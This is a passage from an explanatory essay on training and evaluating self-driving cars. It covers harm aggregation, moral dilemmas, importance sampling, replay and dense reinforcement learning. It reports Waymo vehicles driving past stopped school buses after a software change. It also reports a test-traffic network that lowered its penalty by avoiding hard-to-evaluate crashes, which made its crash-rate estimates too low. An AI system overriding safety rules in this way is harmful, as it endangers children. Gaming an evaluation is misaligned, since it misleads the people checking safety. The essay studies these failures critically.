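NHTSA opened an investigation that October, after a media report of a Waymo car passing a bus in Atlanta. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA in December for 3,067 vehicles, gives the company's explanation. Waymo's software included features that kept the cars out of the way of priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. A release in August 2025 changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users. Some cars stopping for a school bus then calculated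 that they might be blocking it or another priority vehicle, and drove on. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. It installed a fix in all the vehicles between 5 and 17 November.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US transport accident investigator, describes a later violation in Austin on 12 January. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. It then prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, and there was no crash.

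Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports another case, in which a car stopped briefly and then proceeded while a student was crossing the street. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the fix had been adequate, because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

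Waymo's safety chief defended the company's record in *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses in Texas* (CBS News, January 2026), saying that there had been no collisions and that its cars performed better around school buses than human drivers. The Austin school district had already asked Waymo to stop operating while its buses were on the road, and Waymo had refused.

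The absence of collisions is weak evidence. By then Austin had recorded at least two dozen violations, and from 24 passes without a collision we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the chance of a collision is below about 12% per pass. Waymo also said that human drivers in Austin had committed more than 10,000 such violations a year, but that total can't be compared with Waymo's without knowing how often each group encountered a stopped bus.

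If the true chance of hitting a child is 1 in 10,000 per illegal pass, and each collision causes 0.3 deaths on average, as in the four-scenario table, then each pass causes an average of 0.00003 deaths, about a seventh of the harm from one parking scrape. If the chance is close to the 12% limit, each pass causes about 0.035 deaths, more than a thousand times as many. A developer who can't tell which case is true has a practical reason to count the violation itself as a failure, without waiting for a collision.

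There is also a moral reason, which would remain even if the lower figure were right. Children step out from a school bus on the understanding that traffic has stopped. A car that drives past takes that protection away, even if no child is in its path. People who judge actions only by their results will give this reason little weight, and better data won't change their minds. A developer therefore has to decide openly whether a harmless violation counts. If it does, the developer could give each violation a fixed penalty, cap the rate of violations, or rank the rule above aims such as making progress.

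### Four ways of adding up harm

Once each outcome has a figure for harm, the developer has to combine the figures. The simplest method is to add them, which is the basis of both expected harm and avoidable harm. A hundred injuries counted as 0.01 deaths each then equal one death, and the total is the same whoever is harmed.

Maximin prefers the policy whose worst outcome is least bad, regardless of how likely each policy's worst outcome is.

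Conditional value at risk lies between the two. It is the average of the worst cases, where the developer chooses what share of cases to include. For a loss L and a level α between 0 and 1,

CVaR_α(L) = min over c of { c + E[max(L − c, 0)] / (1 − α) }

With α = 0.95, the formula gives the average of the worst 5% of outcomes. The minimizing value of c is the threshold where the worst 5% begins, and the second term adds the average amount by which those outcomes exceed it. The formula gives the ordinary average at α = 0 and approaches the worst case as α approaches 1.

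Applying these methods to the four-scenario table means treating each mile as one outcome, with a loss of zero unless the policy fails. Over a billion miles, the table implies 10 failures with wrong-way drivers, 10 with children, 5 in ordinary braking and 500 parking scrapes. The rows below show the results, in deaths, if training brings one scenario to its lowest achievable failure chance and leaves the others unchanged.

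| Scenario improved | Plain sum | Average of worst 20 miles | Average of worst 10 miles | Worst mile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.15 | 0.90 | 1.50 | 1.5 |
| Child stepping out | 15.90 | 0.79 | 1.50 | 1.5 |
| Wrong-way driver | 16.65 | 0.83 | 1.38 | 1.5 |

Practising the scenario with the child ranks higher under the plain sum, and also under conditional value at risk if that covers the worst 20 miles in a billion. The worst 10 are all crashes with wrong-way drivers, so if the measure covers only those, practising the child scenario gains nothing. The ranking switches between 16 and 17 miles. Because α sets how many of the worst miles count, it decides which people the training protects, and a developer should be able to defend its value on grounds other than the ranking it produces. The worst cases also have the least data behind them.

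Maximin gives no guidance in this example, because some crashes with wrong-way drivers remain whatever the policy learns. It is more useful when the developer applies it to people. Someone who lives beside a robotaxi depot may be exposed to far more risk than anyone else in the city, and training on the streets around the depot could reduce that risk.

The fourth method ranks rules by priority. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) lists 19 driving rules, starting with avoiding collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users, then avoiding collisions with vehicles, and ending with passenger comfort. Breaking a rule adds 2^m penalty points, where m is the number of rules with lower priority. If four rules are in strict order, breaking them adds 8, 4, 2 and 1 points respectively. Breaking the top rule is therefore scored as worse than breaking the other three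 together, which adds 7 points.

Chang and colleagues tested their ordering on a data set in which people had compared possible paths for a car in 92 scenarios. The ordering agreed with the people's preferences 80.9% of the time. That is close to the most one could expect, since the median annotator agreed with the overall preference only about 84% of the time. The result suggests that the ordering matches common opinion, which could be wrong.

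Some of the disagreements were about responsibility. In one scenario, several pedestrians came close to the car, and the rules favoured swerving away to leave them more room. Most people preferred the car to hold its course because the pedestrians had created the problem. Chang and colleagues accept that priorities depend on context, and let users reorder groups of rules. For an ambulance on duty, for example, users could rank progress above staying on the correct side of the road.

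None of the 19 rules mentions school buses, but a user could add a rule that does. If staying stopped for the bus ranked above keeping out of its way, a car whose software classified it as blocking the bus would still wait. Waymo's recall report describes its remedy in similar terms.

Strict ordering works less well for sharing out practice. With collisions involving vulnerable road users at the top, the scenario with the child would come before the one with the wrong-way driver, even if the wrong-way driver caused ten times as much avoidable harm. And because no policy reduces such collisions to zero, the lower rules might never get any practice. A developer can avoid this by setting a maximum failure rate for each rule and moving down the list once the policy meets it. When two scenarios both exceed their limits, the developer can use the ordering to choose between them, which the limits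 alone would not allow.

### Should a car practise moral dilemmas?

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the version for self-driving cars, a vehicle can no longer stop and must hit one person or another. Philosophers disagree about whether such cases are of any use to developers.

Roff (2018) argues in *The folly of trolleys* that trolley problems mostly distract from the real ethical choices. A self-driving car makes a long series of decisions under uncertainty, whereas the bystander in a trolley problem makes a single decision and knows exactly what will happen. A system would need hundreds or perhaps thousands of varied examples to learn what to do in a dilemma. Somebody would also have to specify the right answer in advance, and philosophers have not agreed on one.

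The point about repetition is weaker now that simulators can run the same case thousands of times. The point about the right answer is much stronger, and it affects the importance score as well as the learning. Suppose a car will kill five people if it keeps going and one if it swerves. If only the number of deaths matters, a policy that swerves saves four lives, so the dilemma has a large avoidable harm per event. If it is wrong to redirect harm onto someone who was safe, no policy is better than keeping going, and the avoidable harm is zero. The developer therefore has to decide which action is right before working out how much practice the dilemma deserves.

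Himmelreich, a philosopher who worked with engineers at Stanford, argues in The Conversation that everyday situations raise harder questions. Any car moving faster than walking pace cannot avoid a child who runs out at the last second, but nobody would accept cars that travel at walking pace. Engineers have to choose how much faster to go, and every car with that software will then drive at the speed they choose. Himmelreich also cites research from Portland that found twice as many cars passed black pedestrians waiting to cross as white ones. A policy that learned to yield by copying human drivers could learn this pattern too.

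On this view, training time should go to crossings, turns and junctions, where a small change in behaviour affects many people. Roff's objection still applies to these everyday situations. To train a policy to pass a row of parked cars, someone must decide how much delay to accept for a given reduction in risk to a child. But the answer is a matter of degree, which is an advantage because a city can start with one speed and lower it later. Roff probably wouldn't disagree, since the essay mainly calls for more scrutiny of the objectives that engineers give these systems.

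Lin, whom Roff quotes, defends dilemmas as a way to test principles. They isolate questions such as whether the number of people harmed matters and whether killing is worse than letting die. Lin adds that a car's designers have time to think, unlike a driver in an emergency, and so bear more responsibility for bad outcomes. Testing with dilemmas requires hardly any training time. A developer could test a trained policy on a few dozen of them, or calculate how its reward would score each option, and look for results that nobody intended. For example, the reward would need changing if the car would swerve towards a cyclist to avoid damaging its bumper.

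The German commission concluded that genuine dilemmas can't be standardised, or programmed in a way that is beyond ethical question. It wants vehicles to drive defensively enough to prevent such situations. This suggests training on the seconds before a dilemma, when the car could still slow down. People agree on what the car should do in those seconds, and much of the harm is still avoidable, so practising them seems a much better use of simulator time than practising the choice of victim.

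### An experiment with 200 dilemmas

In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on driving dilemmas. They wrote 200 scenarios in which braking could not prevent a collision, and the network had to choose between keeping its course, swerving left and swerving right. Each scenario was a list of 40 numbers, such as the car's speed and the number of pedestrians in each direction. They trained the network on 160 scenarios for two million steps, or about 12,500 per scenario, and tested it on the other 40.

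A set of written rules supplied the right answers. The utilitarian version chose the action that hit the fewest pedestrians, which was swerving left in 100 scenarios, keeping course in 60 and swerving right in 40. Mbrice and colleagues also asked two people with no training in ethics to judge which outcome in each pair was more ethical. A second network learned to predict these judgements, and its predictions made up 70% of the reward.

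With this reward, the network chose the utilitarian answer in 17 of the 40 test scenarios (42.5%). When Mbrice and colleagues removed the human judgements and trained it directly on a reward from the simulated environment, accuracy peaked at 90.3%. They conclude that the two raters had favoured self-sacrifice and inaction over redirecting harm, and that the network had learned this preference from them.

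That may be part of the explanation, but something else also seems to have gone wrong. The network never swerved left, even though that was the right answer in half of all the scenarios, but it still swerved right. A reluctance to intervene would not obviously make a network avoid only one direction. Mbrice and colleagues report that the learned reward had overfitted to noise in the human judgements. A network that always swerved left would probably have done better across the full set than the trained one did.

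The two accuracy figures being compared probably don't come from the same test, since no whole number of correct answers out of 40 gives 90.3%. Two raters are also far too few to show what people in general prefer, as Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge. In a second version of the experiment, based on Kant's ethics, the right answer was always to keep course. The network learned this reliably, but a program that ignored its input would have done equally well.

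The experiment supports half of Roff's argument. The network had plenty of repetition and could learn an answer once someone had chosen it, but deciding which answer to reward was difficult.

### An experiment with ordinary traffic

Li and Okhrin applied ethical costs to everyday driving. They trained policies in a simulator on 1,300 scenarios from Waymo's recordings in six American cities, then tested them on 75 others. The policies earned rewards for steady progress and comfort, subject to a limit on ethical cost.

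The cost has three parts. The first is the average risk to everyone involved, where risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by its harm. The second is the average difference in risk between pairs of people, which discourages making one person bear most of the danger. The third, a form of maximin, is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely. For comparison, Li and Okhrin trained "selfish" policies that counted only the risk to their own vehicle, and a standard policy without this cost.

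The cost was close to zero for most of training, with occasional spikes, so a policy that revisited its past experience at random would seldom see the dangerous moments again. Li and Okhrin used prioritised replay, which revisits some stored moments more often than others. A moment was replayed more often if the policy had badly mispredicted the reward or the cost that would follow, and the larger of the two errors counted for more. The method therefore prioritises prediction error and selects for danger only indirectly, so a dangerous moment that the policy already predicts well gets little extra replay.

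The results below are for the strictest cost limit. The figures after the plus-or-minus signs show the spread.

| Policy | Risk to others | Risk to own vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, no ethical cost | 0.398 ± 0.177 | 0.082 ± 0.054 |
| Ethical cost, no prioritised replay | 0.165 ± 0.135 | 0.049 ± 0.020 |
| Selfish cost, prioritised replay | 0.099 ± 0.070 | 0.041 ± 0.014 |
| Ethical cost, prioritised replay | 0.071 ± 0.074 | 0.029 ± 0.016 |

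The full method imposed the least risk on others, including at the two looser limits. In one test scenario, the car was behind a cyclist on a two-way road with heavy oncoming traffic. It tried to squeeze past under the standard policy but stayed back under the full method.

Prioritised replay seems to have mattered at least as much as whose risk the cost included. At the strictest limit, the selfish policy with prioritised replay was safer for other people than the ethical policy without it, but at the middle limit it was less safe. Counting other people's risk did not necessarily make the car less safe for its own passengers. The ethical policy put its own vehicle at less risk than the selfish policy did at the two stricter limits, but at more risk at the loosest.

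The results are promising, but the test was fairly small. For the best policy, the spread in risk to others is about as large as the average. Li and Okhrin assumed that the car perceives its surroundings accurately, and they measured success with the same kind of risk estimate they used in training. They didn't remove the three terms of the cost one at a time, so it is unclear whether the equality and maximin terms contributed anything beyond the average. The experiment shows that rewards and replay can change the risk a car poses to other people, but all the policies trained on the same pool of scenarios, so it doesn't test whether choosing different scenarios would also change that risk.

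### Why practice cannot replace the reward

A developer might hope to make a policy more ethical simply by having it practise the morally important scenarios more often. To see why this isn't enough, let q(s) be how often the policy practises scenario s, and let R(s, a) be the average reward for taking action a in it. Training tries to maximise

Σ q(s) · R(s, a)

If the policy can tell the scenarios apart, it can choose a separate action for each. The best action in scenario s is then the one with the highest R(s, a), for any q(s) above zero. More practice helps the policy find that action sooner and carry it out more reliably.

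Suppose a driving policy meets a stopped school bus. Driving past scores 1 point for the time saved, but 1 pass in 10,000 ends in a collision, which loses 1,000 points. Passing therefore scores 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 points on average and waiting scores 0, so practising this scenario a million times will make the policy very good at driving past school buses. If the developer adds a 5-point penalty for breaking the rule against passing, the average score for passing falls to −4.1 and the policy learns to wait. Similarly, researchers found that selecting practice scenarios for their realism did not make the driving itself realistic.

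Waymo's recall report also describes a conflict between two aims, and it doesn't suggest that the cars had encountered too few school buses. The company told CBS News that its cars encountered thousands of them each week. The incident on 12 January had a different cause. The car stopped correctly, then acted on a wrong answer from a person.

A good reward is just as useless without practice, because a policy cannot learn from a penalty for passing school buses if its training never includes any school buses.

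Practising one scenario more often can change the policy's choices when it cannot tell that scenario from another. Suppose 1 parked van in 10,000 hides a child. Driving past at full speed gains 1 point, and hitting a child loses 1,000. At the natural odds, the expected loss is 0.1 points and the policy keeps its speed. If the developer puts a child behind 1 van in 100 during training, the expected loss rises to 10 points and the policy slows down for every van. Raising the penalty a hundredfold would have had the same effect. The developer may well want the slower driving, but the policy has learned it from false odds, which will also distort any other decision that depends on how often children stand behind vans.

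## How can rare events be practised more often without teaching the wrong odds?

The policy that slowed down for every parked van had learned from odds a hundred times too high. A developer can avoid this without making the policy practise the hidden child any less often. The developer records how much the sampling exaggerates the frequency of each case, then scales down the weight of that case's results by the same factor. Engineers use this technique, called importance sampling, both to measure how often a policy fails and to train one.

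### Sampling at one set of odds, averaging at another

Let p(s) be the natural probability of scenario s, q(s) the probability with which the developer samples it, and h(s) the average harm in it. The natural average of the harm is

Σ p(s) · h(s) = Σ q(s) · [p(s) / q(s)] · h(s)

The two sides are equal because q(s) cancels. The right-hand side is an average over scenarios drawn from q, so the developer can sample from q, multiply each result by p(s)/q(s), known as the likelihood ratio or importance weight, and take the mean. According to *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022), q must be above zero for every case that can occur naturally and end in the failure being measured for the estimate to be right on average.

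In the invented four-scenario table, ordinary braking makes up 99% of all events. Suppose the developer gives it 10% of the samples and most of the rest to the two deadliest scenarios.

| Scenario | Natural share | Sampling share | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary braking ahead | 0.99 | 0.1 | 9.9 |
| Parking scrape | 0.0099 | 0.1 | 0.099 |
| Child stepping out | 0.000099 | 0.5 | 0.0002 |
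| Wrong-way driver | 0.000004 | 0.3 | 0.000013 |

The sampled events cause an average of 0.228 deaths each, nearly all in crashes with wrong-way drivers. The natural average is 0.0000036, so the sampled average is about 63,000 times too high. Multiplying each outcome by its likelihood ratio brings the average back to 0.0000036.

To estimate the average harm with a standard error of 10%, the developer would need about 36 million events in their natural proportions but only about 8,200 with the new shares. According to Corso and colleagues, if failures have probability μ, natural sampling needs more than (1 − μ)/(με²) samples to achieve a relative error below ε. For a failure probability of one in a billion and an error of 10%, that comes to 10^11 samples.

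### Training with the correction and without it

A developer who applies the likelihood ratios in training maximises the average reward at natural odds, however often each scenario is sampled. In the example with the parked vans, a child stands behind 1 van in 10,000 on the road and 1 in 100 in training, so the policy practises with a hundred times as many children. The likelihood ratio is 0.01 for a van with a child and about 1.01 for a van without one. The expected loss from driving past at full speed is then 0.01 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 0.1 points, the same as on the road, so the policy keeps its speed.

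Leaving the correction out has the same effect as training at natural odds with every reward and penalty multiplied by q/p. With the shares in the table, the multiplier is about 0.1 for ordinary braking, 10 for parking, 5,000 for the child who steps out and 76,000 for the wrong-way driver. A death caused by the wrong-way driver therefore counts 15 times as much as the child's death. Developers who choose sampling shares for convenience and skip the correction adopt a ratio like this, which few of them would defend.

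There are still good reasons to skip the correction. When the policy can tell the scenarios apart, the correction mainly makes it learn less from rare events. With a ratio of 0.0002, each encounter with the child changes the policy 1/5,000 as much as it would without the correction. In a limited training run, the policy might never become good at avoiding the child.

The correction also needs the natural frequencies, which may be guesses for the rarest scenarios. If a developer skips the correction, a policy that has to act on odds still relies on a guess, because it learns the sampling shares as the odds. A developer can usually leave the correction out for hazards that the policy can see, such as a child already in the road, but it matters much more for hazards that the policy has to anticipate. To add caution around parked vans, a developer would do better to raise the penalty for hitting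 a child than to distort the sampling shares, because other people can find and question the penalty more easily.

### How the weights go wrong

Importance sampling can also make an estimate worse. With the shares above, 91% of the remaining variance comes from ordinary braking, which causes the least harm of the four scenarios. A run of 8,200 events includes about 820 cases of braking. Only about one run in 1,200 includes a braking failure, but that failure gets a weight of 9.9 and makes the estimate more than four times too high. If the developer gave braking just over half the samples and divided nearly all the rest equally between the child and the wrong-way driver, 2,550 events would be enough. The best shares for measuring harm are therefore not the best for practice, since the policy has little left to learn about braking.

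Leaving a scenario out altogether is worse. If the developer forgot the wrong-way driver, the estimate would settle at 3.15 deaths per billion miles instead of 18.15. More samples would not correct this, and nothing in the results would reveal the error.

Long episodes cause a different problem. If the developer changes the odds of what other road users do at every moment, the weight of a whole drive is the product of the likelihood ratios at each step. Suppose another car speeds up or slows down with equal chance ten times a second, and the developer changes the odds to 60:40. The average squared weight is 1.04 after one step but about 43 billion after 600 steps, or one minute. The developer then needs roughly 43 billion times as many drives to estimate something unrelated to the other car's speed as precisely as before. With odds of 55:45, the factor is still about 400. A handful of drives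 with enormous weights almost entirely determine the result.

Developers can limit how large the weights get by drawing some samples from the natural distribution. If a tenth of the samples come from it, and each sample's weight is its natural probability divided by its probability under the whole mixture, no weight can exceed 10. Corso and colleagues describe this as defensive importance sampling.

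In *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021) instead set a minimum on the sampling probability, which keeps the ratio at each step bounded. They tested the method in a small grid world where a trained policy failed about 4 times in 1,000. The method needed 552 episodes to estimate this rate, compared with 19,306 for natural sampling. The reduction in simulated time was smaller, from 78,300 steps to 8,884, because the method's episodes were longer.

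The gains were modest in an early application to a complete driving system. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) built a simulator that fed camera images to a neural network driving on a multi-lane motorway, and used recorded traffic to model how other drivers behave. They then searched for better sampling odds with the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly draws a batch of scenarios and shifts the odds towards the most dangerous ones. To keep the ratios stable, they had to restrict which odds the search could consider. Sampling with the new odds produced dangerous events 2 to 20 times as often as natural sampling.

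O'Kelly and colleagues also point out that once the search has found a set of failures, the developer can use the natural probabilities to rank them by how likely each is in ordinary traffic, and repair the most likely ones first. Multiplying each probability by the failure's severity would bring the ranking closer to expected harm.

### Learning from exaggerated rare events

Reinforcement learning often relies on estimates of a state's value, which is the total reward a policy can expect from that state onward, usually with later rewards discounted. *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events* (Frank, Mannor and Precup, 2008) shows how to learn these values when a rare event can be disastrous, such as a gust of wind that rolls a robot over.

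In their method, the event strikes at each step with a known small probability ε. The simulator lets the developer raise this to ε̂ but leaves everything else unchanged. After each step from state s to state s′ with reward r, the program updates its estimate V:

V(s) ← V(s) + α · [w · (r + γ · V(s′)) − V(s)]

Here α sets how far the estimate moves and γ is the discount factor. The weight w is ε/ε̂ if the event occurred and (1 − ε)/(1 − ε̂) if it did not.

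The program also adjusts ε̂ automatically. It starts by producing the event half the time, then moves towards the share of the state's value that the event contributes. If gusts account for 30 points of expected loss and everything else for 10, the simulator produces a gust in three steps out of four. Upper and lower limits on ε̂ keep both gusts and ordinary steps occurring.

Frank and colleagues proved that the estimates converge on the true values, but their method only evaluates a fixed policy. They also assumed that the learner's actions don't affect the chance of the rare event. This is roughly true of a burst tyre but not of many other driving hazards. For example, a car that follows too closely makes emergencies more likely.

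Siew, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *FIRE*, went from evaluating a policy to learning one. Their program decides where to run mobile users' computing jobs, given that servers occasionally fail and backups cost money. It practises in a simulator where failures are more frequent than in reality, and reweights what it learns. They proved that the basic version converges on the policy that is optimal at the true failure rate. Earlier proofs did not cover this case because they assumed a fixed policy. Without the weights, the program would pay for far too many backups, much as the driving policy slowed for too many vans. Siew and colleagues also proposed a version with neural networks, which driving would require, but their convergence proof covers only the basic version.

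A developer can also reduce the noise without changing any odds. The update above is a form of temporal-difference learning, in which each state's estimate builds on the estimate for the next state. *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction* compares this method with averaging outcomes over complete episodes, and proves that temporal-difference learning can reach a given relative accuracy far more efficiently in systems with a finite number of states. In driving, a program that has already learned the danger of tailgating can mark down any action that leads to it, without waiting for a crash each time.

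### Replaying some moments more often than others

Prioritised experience replay, which Li and Okhrin used in their experiment on ethical costs, changes the odds after the driving is over. In the usual version, each moment i in the buffer of stored experience has a priority pᵢ based on its prediction error, and the program draws it with probability

P(i) = pᵢ^α / Σ pₖ^α

With α = 0, every moment is equally likely, and a higher α favours the surprising ones more strongly. The program then multiplies the update from each moment by

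wᵢ = (1 / (N · P(i)))^β

where N is the number of moments in the buffer. With β = 1, this is the full likelihood ratio, and with β = 0 there is no correction. Developers commonly start with a β between 0 and 1 and raise it to 1 as training goes on.

Suppose the program replays a near-miss 100 times as often as it would under uniform sampling. At β = 1, each replay has a weight of 0.01, so the near-miss has no more total influence than any other moment. At β = 0.5, the weight is 0.1 and the near-miss has ten times the usual influence. A partial correction suits the early stages, when the policy is changing quickly and an exact average would soon be out of date, but correct odds matter more by the end of training.

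Even with a full correction, the replay weights restore only the odds in the buffer. If the simulator put children behind vans a hundred times too often, those scenes are just as overrepresented in the buffer, and the replay weights don't correct that. Correcting it requires a separate likelihood ratio for how the simulator chose its scenarios.

### Dense reinforcement learning

Replay still leaves the program with a vast number of moments in which nothing important could have happened. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues removed these moments from the training data. They wanted to test a self-driving car efficiently, so they trained a network to control the surrounding traffic and left the car under test unchanged.

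Feng and colleagues call a state uncritical if no available action changes the expected outcome. Most states are uncritical for traffic that is trying to cause a crash, because nothing a car 100 metres away does will affect the next second. In practice, they estimated the chance of a crash within a short time, such as one second, and treated a state as uncritical if that chance was effectively zero.

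The program discards any drive that contains no critical state. From the remaining drives, it removes the uncritical steps and joins the critical ones as if they were consecutive. In one simulated crash, a car cut in and forced the self-driving car to brake. After 28 uncritical steps, or 2.8 seconds, another car changed lanes and caused a collision. Early in training, the value estimates for such uncritical steps are close to random, so the signal from the crash has to pass through 28 noisy estimates before it reaches the cut-in that made the crash possible. If each step passed back 95% of the signal, only 24% would arrive. Once the program has joined the critical steps, the signal reaches the cut-in in a single step.

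In their first experiment, Feng and colleagues trained a network to cause crashes. It controlled the eight cars nearest the self-driving car on a three-lane motorway, and every tenth of a second it chose one of 33 actions for each. That gives about 1.4 trillion combinations per step. The network earned 20 points for a crash and nothing otherwise. Dense learning removed 80.5% of the drives completely and 99.3% of all steps from the training data. The network trained on the remaining data learned to cause crashes, while one trained on all the data made no progress.

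The second experiment combined dense learning with importance sampling, because causing crashes is not enough to measure a crash rate. Nearly all the traffic behaved naturally. At critical moments, the network set the probability that the most dangerous nearby car would make a hostile manoeuvre. This largely avoids the problem with long episodes, because the likelihood ratio differs from 1 only where the network intervenes. The program skipped 99.78% of steps in this experiment, so a minute of driving contained one or two critical steps on average, and its weight was a product of one or two factors instead of 600.

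The main difficulty was the reward. Feng and colleagues wanted the sampling odds that minimise noise in the estimated crash rate, so they penalised the network for each crash in proportion to that crash's likelihood ratios. A crash with a large weight can distort the estimate, so the network learns to sample such crashes more often, which lowers their weight.

But a network that generates its own training data can also reduce this penalty by avoiding crashes that are hard to evaluate. The estimated crash rate would then be too low. Feng and colleagues observed this underestimate and prevented it by collecting all the training data under a fixed rule, with a hostile manoeuvre 1% of the time.

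The results below are for drives of 400 metres on a two-lane motorway.

| Measure | Natural traffic | Learned traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per test, before reweighting | 1.58 × 10^-7 | 3.21 × 10^-3 |
| Tests needed for the chosen precision | 1.9 × 10^8 | 9.1 × 10^4 |

The learned traffic made crashes about 20,000 times as common, so each one was weighted on average as about a twenty-thousandth of a crash. With this weighting, the overall crash rate, types of crash, collision speeds and pattern of near-misses all matched those in natural traffic to within the precision of the experiment.

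The number of tests fell by a factor of about 2,100, which is much less than 20,000. Reaching the chosen precision takes about 30 crashes in natural traffic but about 290 in the learned traffic, because the crashes in the learned traffic have unequal weights and each adds less to the precision of the estimate.

Feng and colleagues then put a real car on two test tracks and surrounded it with simulated traffic. The car needed 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, while natural traffic would have required more than 20 million on each. This speed-up of about 10^5 cannot be compared with the earlier one, because the team used simpler traffic models to keep the number of physical tests manageable.

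The method covers the movements of other vehicles on roads of different shapes, but not weather or damaged signs. It also needs a prediction of where the car under test is vulnerable. In *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024) warn that a closely related method may underestimate the crash rate if the car is unsafe in situations that the stand-in model handles well, because the traffic will rarely create those situations. They use several stand-in models and adjust the mix as results come in, which reduces the risk of missing such situations but cannot eliminate it.

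### From training the traffic to training the driver

Feng and colleagues noted that the near-misses their traffic produced could also speed up the training of the car itself, but left this to later work. The method is hard to transfer to training because a driving policy also earns rewards for progress and comfort. In almost every state, some action is therefore better than another, so almost every state counts as critical under the strict definition.

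The same laboratory has since trained the car on simulated crashes and near-misses together. University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026) reports a 90% improvement in safety performance in the study, measured at the university's test track. Henry Liu, who leads the work, describes a "seesaw problem" in which engineers train a policy to fix one weakness and a new one appears elsewhere. Engineers usually respond by adding more crash data, but near-misses are about a thousand times as common as crashes in simulated tests.

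The 90% figure is hard to interpret because the university's account does not specify which measure improved or how safe the car was beforehand. One passage also gives the improvement as "up to 90%". A tenfold drop in crashes would be a large gain, but less impressive if the original policy had been poor.

Other researchers have kept the idea of concentrating on critical moments and changed how they use it:

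- Ran, Liang and Liu (2025), in *A safe lane-changing strategy for autonomous vehicles based on deep Q-networks*, used prioritised replay to train a policy for changing lanes in heavy motorway traffic, and report safer lane changes in simulation.
- *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026) trains a policy to withstand disturbances in what it perceives, and concentrates on the few moments when a disturbance could cause a crash.
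- *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) brings in an expert when the system's own estimate of danger, which it calls fear, is high. The expert had to step in less often as the policy improved.

*Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (Guan and Li, 2026) argues that choosing whole scenarios is too coarse. A scenario that ends in a crash usually begins with states that the policy handles well, and may end with states from which no policy could recover. Training on all of them can spoil good behaviour in the early states and achieves nothing in the unrecoverable ones. It is more useful to practise the states in between, where the current policy would eventually crash but a better one could still recover. This applies the idea of avoidable harm to single moments.

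To find those states, the method first marks every state that is already unsafe, such as a collision. It then works backwards, marking each state from which the current policy would end up in a marked one. The unmarked states form the policy's feasible set, where it can continue safely. Each state outside this set gets a recoverability score of β^k, where k is the smallest number of steps in which any policy could safely return to the set and β is between 0 and 1. A state with no safe way back scores zero. If β is 0.9, a state three steps from the feasible set scores about 0.73.

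Guan and Li keep the original policy π frozen and train a second network, δ, to correct it:

π_new(s) = π(s) + g(s) · δ(s)

The gate g(s) is 1 in recoverable states and 0 in the feasible set. Practising emergencies, however often, therefore cannot change ordinary driving or carry false odds into it. In simulations of 1,708 urban scenarios, the edited policy had 48% fewer safety incidents than the original and drove about as well otherwise.

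Just over half the incidents remained. The mathematical guarantee of safety covers only disturbances from which the car can recover, and it assumes each action has a single predictable result. In practice, neural networks estimate which states are feasible and recoverable, and those estimates can be wrong.

The gate also works less well for dangers that the car cannot see. If a child is hidden behind a van, the state looks the same as it would with nobody there, so the correction might start only once the child is visible, when it may be too late to stop. The original policy has to slow the car beforehand, and that policy still needs realistic odds.

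## Which recorded drives should a system that learns by imitation study?

Reinforcement learning attaches a penalty to every collision, so a dangerous moment stands out from the driving around it. Imitation learning has no such signal. In its simplest form, known as behaviour cloning, training maximises

E[log π(a | s)]

where s is what the expert perceived at a recorded moment, a is what the expert did, π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes the same action, and E is the average over all recorded moments. Every moment counts equally. Suppose a recording contains 600 moments of cruising and one in which the driver brakes for a child. A policy that brakes with a probability of only 1% scores 4.6 less at that moment than one that is certain to brake. It can make up the whole difference by becoming 0.8% more likely to match the driver in each of the other 600.

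A policy trained by imitation can look realistic and still hit things. In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) examined 40 failures of one imitation policy and found that it had clipped something beside it in 16 of them. They suspect this happened because its training did not penalise collisions.

A developer can partly compensate by choosing which recordings the policy studies. Unfiltered fleet logs are a poor choice because so little happens in them. *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula* (Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2022) reports that in about half of a random sample of Waymo's logs, the recording car was the only road user moving. In another quarter, others were moving but not necessarily close enough to matter. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a later Waymo project that searched 6,391,012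 miles of logs for unusual and challenging situations. Automatic filters picked out 6,888 miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those, or roughly 0.03% of the total.

### Waymo's difficulty model

Bronstein and colleagues wanted to find the demanding segments without simulating the policy on every recorded drive, which would have taken far too much computation. They used results that Waymo's routine testing already produced. In these tests, new versions of the planning software take over the recording car in a simulated replay of a logged drive. A segment gets the label 1 if the planner causes a collision or near-miss, and 0 otherwise. The training set had 5,600 positive examples and 80,000 negative ones. Failures are so rare that the team reached this ratio only by discarding the vast majority of the negatives.

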